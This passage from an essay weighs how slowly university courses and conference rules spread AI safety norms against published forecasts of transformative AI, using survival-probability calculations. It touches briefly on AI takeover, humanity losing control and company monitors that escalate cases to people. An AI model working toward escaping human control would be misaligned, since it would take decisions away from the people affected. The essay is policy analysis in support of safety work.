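Supervision can also become a formality. Human code review is now a bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives reviewers a reason to approve changes they haven't fully understood. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Engineers who have lost track of their work can't enforce a norm, even if they firmly believe in it.

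### Apprenticeship

New employees at Anthropic have usually started with tasks that someone else specified, such as fixing a broken button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and the most senior employees decide what the team should build next. Claude now does much of the work at the first two stages, so engineers may lose practice at much more than simple entry-level tasks.

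Doctoral students face a similar problem. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) describes scientists who try out ideas with an AI system that replies in minutes, where a student might have needed a week or a month. This saves the scientist time but deprives the student of a chance to learn how to frame a problem. The essay argues that if research no longer needs students' labour, professors will have to choose to involve them as a form of mentorship, despite the delay. The essay draws on conversations with researchers and has no data on skills or employment, so it can't show how common this is.

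The studies of mentors and obstetricians suggest that young researchers and doctors also absorb norms from the people they work with. An Anthropic employee described office life as an economy of small favours, each of which created "a little mutual awareness", and called every request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". Newcomers learn from exchanges with colleagues which shortcuts those colleagues disapprove of. With fewer such exchanges, they may rely more on what they learned at university, which would make courses more important. They may just as well pick up their standards, good or bad, from the AI system they work with all day.

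The loss would take years to show. The people who will make design decisions in the next two or three years are already trained, but a company that hires few juniors in 2026 could run short of experienced supervisors in the 2030s, if it still needs them. Companies could deliberately preserve some of the apprenticeship. For example, a junior engineer at Anthropic could judge each of the 50 or so cases a week that the company's monitors send to people, and then hear what a senior colleague decided and why.

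## Setting the lags against the forecasts

A conference rule can change the content of papers within a year, while a new required course takes 7 to 31 years to produce a senior practitioner. Whether either is too slow depends on when transformative AI arrives, and forecasters disagree about that by decades. They also predict different events, so an average of their dates would not estimate when any one of those events will happen.

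### What the forecasters are predicting

The shortest recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and known for its AI 2027 scenario. On 10 November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. This means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than employ the world's best human researchers without it. The update also forecast a later milestone, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually every task. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

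Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, gives transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within three years and a 10 per cent chance of taking more than a hundred.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,800 people have answered Anthony's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A company could announce such a system well before it changed the world. In October 2025 the median forecast was June 2033, with a 25% chance of a date before mid-October 2028 and a 25% chance of one after June 2045. According to Longterm Wiki, the median had moved to September 2032 by March 2026, and Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032 in July 2026.

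Two surveys of experts give later dates. AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, so the two figures together imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

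| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system announced | Median October 2032 |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
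| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms most professionals in every non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Only the forecast in the first row came after METR's 5 November report on the speed of Anthropic's research, so some of the other forecasters may have shortened their timelines since.

### How far to trust the November forecast

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed a lot in three months. In its August forecasts, Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance that AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers would arrive by January 2030, and an 80 per cent chance that it would arrive by January 2035. By November, he and his co-authors all expected a superhuman researcher, which is a harder milestone, in 2027.

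METR's report was the biggest reason. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and guessed that AI had caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of that had been less than 4 per cent.

They then extended several trends, including one in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. If AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, it will probably reach the level of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated points to late 2027. The dates are close, but they are not independent, because all three trends rely heavily on data from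 Anthropic.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence because of Anthropic's redactions. Even most people who fear an AI takeover think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to relying on benchmarks at all and compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on real research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that the company's AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it had not released comparable figures. He and METR could therefore both be right, since progress on well-specified tests can speed up at one company while progress on messier work remains slow at another. But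 when a company could do without its researchers depends largely on the messier work.

Others have shortened their timelines without going as far as the AI Futures Project. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is possible but less likely than not. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR report strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it reaches superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster gains within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

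It seems reasonable to shorten a forecast after this evidence, but not to plan as if the date were known. Kokotajlo's dates have moved both ways. Ord recalls that Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace nearly all remote workers was once 2027, and that it then moved later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

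Much of the case that education is too slow rests on how far forecasts have shortened. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant 10 or 20 years. People who held them argued for starting work early because preparation could take that long, and most of the courses considered here would have fitted into that time. A commenter replied that timelines have become short only within tech circles. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. Professors who share their view will feel little urgency about revising a degree.

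### Multiplying value by the chance of being in time

The survival probability is the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived by a given date. Suppose a channel achieves nothing until a lag of L years has passed and then delivers its full value, V. If work that matures after transformative AI is worth nothing, the channel's expected value is:

expected value = V × S(L)

S(L) is the survival probability after L years. The table below gives it for four lags, counted from January 2027.

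| Lag | Date | Ord | Metaculus, October 2025 | Kokotajlo, before November 2026 | Kokotajlo, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | January 2028 | 94% | 82% | 84% | 50% |
| 3 years | January 2030 | 86% | 68% | 57% | 34% |
| 6 years | January 2033 | 73% | 52% | 37% | 22% |
| 10 years | January 2037 | 56% | 43% | 24% | 14% |

Kokotajlo's unadjusted figures come from Ord's essay, which reports Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast implies a 28 per cent chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next and 13 per cent in the one after. The chance that it has not yet arrived is therefore 72 per cent in January 2029, 37 per cent in January 2033 and 24 per cent in January 2037. The figures for 2028 and 2030 are linear interpolations from these points, his tenth percentile (taken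 as mid-2027) and his median (mid-2030).

Ord's column also joins three points with straight lines: 90 per cent in spring 2029, 80 per cent in spring 2031 and 50 per cent in mid-2038. The Metaculus column joins the median and quartiles from October 2025.

The last column is an illustration, not anyone's forecast. It uses the midpoint of the 35 to 65 per cent range that Lifland and colleagues give for arrival before 2028, then assumes Kokotajlo's older forecast holds from 2028 onwards.

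The first three forecasts also include some chance of arrival before January 2027. Removing it would raise the Metaculus figures by five to nine points and the others by about five at most. Each column shows what a delay would mean under one forecast, and the columns should not be averaged because they concern different events.

On Ord's figures, a channel with a ten-year lag would have to be about 1.7 times as valuable as one with a one-year lag to match it (94 ÷ 56). On Kokotajlo's older figures, it would have to be 3.5 times as valuable. The slower channel could be that much more valuable, because conference rules have changed what researchers write in papers far more than how they work. But no study has compared the value of a course with that of a conference rule, and many courses may change very little.

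The adjusted column also requires a ratio of about 3.5, because the adjustment changes only the chance of surviving 2027. The adjustment does reduce the value of a one-year channel to half that of one that works immediately. If the November forecast is right, a conference rule announced now may also come too late, and the best option is to persuade people making decisions this month.

### When the effect builds up gradually

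Few channels have their full effect all at once. A new course changes its teacher first, then perhaps a few doctoral students, and only much later a company's senior staff. A channel's expected value is therefore the average of the effect it would have had by each possible arrival date of transformative AI, weighted by the probability of that date.

Suppose a channel reaches a quarter of its full effect after one year, half after three, three quarters after six and all of it after ten. Kokotajlo's older forecast then gives:

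| AI arrives | Probability | Effect reached | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 16% | None | 0% |
| 2028–2029 | 27% | One quarter | 6.8% |
| 2030–2032 | 20% | One half | 10% |
| 2033–2036 | 13% | Three quarters | 9.8% |
| 2037 or later | 24% | All | 24% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **About 50%** |

The channel keeps about half its value, twice what it would keep if the whole effect came after ten years. It keeps 77 per cent on Ord's dates and 30 per cent on the adjusted figures.

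This example is too optimistic for most courses, because adoption usually starts slowly. If the channel had none of its full effect after one year, a tenth after three and two fifths after six, it would keep only 31 per cent on Kokotajlo's older forecast. A department could raise that figure by getting some of the effect early, for example by opening a new course to doctoral students and working engineers.

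Both calculations give the same weight to a norm that matures the week before transformative AI arrives and one that has been in place for years. The older norm would have influenced more systems, so the calculations make slow channels look somewhat better than they are.

### Ord's case for slower projects

Ord argues that people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field, completing a doctorate or training promising students in AI safety.

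Ord's argument starts from the observation that well-informed people disagree widely about AI timelines, and most are individually unsure. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Yet when Erdil, Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra of METR gave their full distributions in 2023, these overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks anyone who adopts a narrow range gives too little credit to people who may see things more clearly.

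Ord then applies this to writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. Since he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving by then, the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. That loss is relatively small, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

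This guess depends heavily on his dates. Under his own distribution, a project that takes six to ten years keeps 56 to 73 per cent of its value. Under Kokotajlo's older distribution, it keeps only 24 to 37 per cent, so a faster option half as good would be the better choice.

Ord's examples are encouraging but selective. When he started writing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he worried that AI might arrive too soon for the book to matter, but there turned out to be time. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, which now has more than 10,000 members who pledge part of their income to charity. AI governance was hardly a field when he first heard of it ten years ago, and now it has hundreds of practitioners. But everyone who looks back on a slow project does so before transformative AI has arrived, so such projects will always look timely in hindsight.

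His argument about how different the future may be is stronger. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, other companies may be leading, China may be ahead in chips, and another president will be in office. A private agreement between one evaluator and one company might be worthless by then. Engineers would carry a norm held across the profession to whichever companies were leading. Courses can also go out of date, but one that teaches how to tell whether a test supports a conclusion should last longer than one about this year's tests.

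### Lawsen's six-year delay

Alex Lawsen (2023), who advised people on careers at 80,000 Hours, applied similar reasoning to doctorates in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*. Lawsen used a Metaculus question about when AGI would arrive. Forecasters gave a 41 per cent chance that it would arrive after January 2029, then six years away, and a 9 per cent chance that it had already arrived. Excluding the 9 per cent raises the chance of arrival after January 2029 to 45 per cent (41 ÷ 91).

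If work after AGI were worth nothing, a person who delayed their career by six years would therefore keep 45 per cent of its value. To make up for the loss, they would have to become a little over twice as effective. The adjusted figures above give 22 per cent for the same delay, so the person would have to become about four and a half times as effective.

Lawsen considers the 45 per cent too pessimistic for a doctorate. Doctoral students do research, and some have produced important work by their second year. Some careers also require a doctorate, so people can't enter them sooner by skipping it. Lawsen expects personal fit to matter much more than timelines, but thinks people should first check whether they can get the job they want without a doctorate. Lawsen also notes that working on the most advanced models is harder at universities than at companies.

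One commenter agreed that fit matters, but thought that fewer people should start doctorates as timelines shorten. Lawsen doubted that anyone should decide centrally what share of the community belongs on each path. The commenter has a point even without central planning, because shorter timelines should deter some people who were undecided about a doctorate, though not those who are outstandingly suited to one. Likewise, a professor who is keen to teach AI safety should probably go ahead, but a long campaign to persuade a reluctant department becomes a worse use of time.

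### Whether early work counts for more

Another commenter thought Lawsen had left out the most important reason for urgency. The AI safety community was growing by at least 40 per cent a year and might still be growing by 10 to 20 per cent when the danger arrived. In a field growing that fast, the same work does more good early on, when few others are doing it. The commenter estimated that a year of community building now was worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in ten years' time. Over ten years, steady growth of 10 per cent a year gives a ratio of 2.6 and 20 per cent gives 6.2, so a ratio of 10 would need faster growth.

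This effect can be larger than the risk of being too late. With growth of 15 per cent a year, someone who waits six years to start contributing does work worth 43 per cent as much, before allowing for timelines. On Ord's dates, the chance that AI arrives first would, by itself, reduce the work's value only to 73 per cent. Together, the two reduce it to about 32 per cent. Ord also treats neglect as a separate multiplier, and says it is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late.

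But the argument is about when people do the work, and a teacher who writes a course in 2027 is working early, even if the students reach senior posts in 2035. The argument is therefore a reason to start a course now rather than later, and gives little reason to reject courses as such. It applies more to the students, who will put off their own contribution while they study.

Norms may not follow the usual pattern of diminishing returns, in which a tenth researcher on a problem often adds less than the first. If nine colleagues already expect honest reporting of failed tests, a tenth can be enough to make everyone else comply. In Centola's naming game, some minorities failed because they were one member short.

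The commenter also argued that research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year would achieve much less than 10 people working for ten years. Norms also spread in sequence, because somebody has to develop a reliable test before colleagues can expect each other to run it.

Lawsen replied that some work becomes more valuable as transformative AI approaches. People who work shortly before it arrives will know better what it looks like. Experienced research leaders may also achieve more in a larger field, if most newcomers are junior and need guidance. This second point supports training people who can mentor, which universities do when they give doctoral students responsibility for teaching.

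### Whether to favour the short timelines

If people can influence the outcome more when AI arrives soon, they should put more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify. The same commenter gave an example in which short (under ten years), medium and long timelines were equally likely, and suggested that it might be best for the community to devote 70 per cent of its effort to the short case and 15 per cent to each of the others. If effort should be proportional to probability times influence, this split implies that effort has about 4.7 times as much influence in the short case as in either of the others.

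Applying that ratio to arrivals within three years reduces the share of the available influence that a channel with a ten-year lag would be in time for, from 56 to 37 per cent on Ord's distribution and from 24 to 9 per cent on Kokotajlo's older one. But the ratio comes from a made-up example, and nobody has measured it.

There are good reasons to think the ratio is above one. Ord accepts that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society will be least ready. He thinks governments still give early arrival too little weight. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk give it plenty, and may now be betting on it rather than just hedging against it. He proposed in his interview with Wiblin (2026) that people specialise, with some preparing for AI next year and others for AI after 2040.

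Influence also depends on who is acting. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, a release manager at a frontier developer may have enormous influence, while a lecturer at a small university has almost none, even if the lecturer concentrates on 2028. The lecturer may do more good by preparing students for 2038, as long as enough of the people who can affect 2028 are working on it. A funder who can pay for either kind of work has to take the argument for concentrating on 2028 more seriously.

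Mowshowitz proposes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Education alone fails the first test. Emergency agreements between companies fail the second if they are the whole plan, because someone has to keep to them after the people who made them have moved on.

Ord warns that forecasters who name a single year can be discredited if that year passes uneventfully. A teacher who builds a course around an intelligence explosion in 2027 takes the same risk. If the date is wrong, students may dismiss the case for testing models along with the forecast.

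### Decisions that come before transformative AI

The calculations so far have used the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline for a norm to be in place, but the decisive choices may come earlier. Mowshowitz distinguishes several possible deadlines, including the point when AI does AI research with no people involved and the point after which human decisions can't change the outcome. Eli Lifland worries that humanity could lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

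The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher may be the more relevant deadline for norms that depend on human researchers. A company would then no longer need people to design its models. Managers might still set goals and decide on releases, but what most engineers had learned about testing would matter much less. If companies settle how to train those AI researchers three years before transformative AI, the six-year row of the table applies to a channel with a three-year lag. On Kokotajlo's older forecast, this lowers the channel's value from 57 to 37 per cent.

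The three safety norms also have different deadlines. A company needs to test for dangerous capabilities before it gives the first dangerous model to anyone, including its own staff. Outside evaluators have to start even earlier if they are to see how the company trains a model. Researchers can start stating the limits of their findings at any time, and readers benefit from the next paper onwards.

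### Norms that still matter afterwards

Some norms may remain useful after transformative AI arrives. Lawsen thought that work after AGI was probably worth something, particularly as Metaculus defined AGI. If a channel that matures too late for the deadline keeps a fraction r of its value, the formula becomes:

expected value = V × [S(L) + r × (1 − S(L))]

With r at 0.3, a ten-year channel keeps 47 per cent of its value on Kokotajlo's older forecast instead of 24 per cent. That value of r is only an example. The right figure is close to zero if AI takes control from people, but it could be high if people stay in charge of very capable systems, because they will still need to decide which ones to trust.

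Ord suggests that people may keep some important jobs for a while, because a superintelligent system fresh from training would be like a brilliant graduate, with enormous ability but no experience of a particular company. Depending on the job, it might need another six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level. Experienced managers and regulators would still be making decisions during that time, so their norms would still matter. But Ord also calls the arrival of transformative AI the deadline for alignment, so norms about training would have to be in place by then, even if norms about use could come later.

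The date of transformative AI also depends partly on what people decide. The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August describe what would happen if companies went as fast as they technically could. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano thinks the industry should probably slow down now. A pause or a slowdown would give slower channels more time to spread safety norms.

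Norms could help bring about such a slowdown. Ord gives the example of human genetic enhancement. Between about 1880 and 1920, he says, intellectuals of every kind discussed eugenics and expected everyone to practise it once it became possible. Scientists later learned how to do much of it, but hardly anyone does, because most people now think it is wrong. The example shows that a norm can hold back a technology, but attitudes took decades to change, so it doesn't show that a norm can form by 2028.

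A slowdown that began for other reasons would still need support to last. Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, while society would need a compelling reason to lift a moratorium. He thinks a long moratorium could come to seem normal and become easier to maintain. Companies and governments would have to agree on it in the next year or two, without much help from today's first-year students. If it lasted into the 2030s, those students would be among the engineers and officials who had to enforce it.
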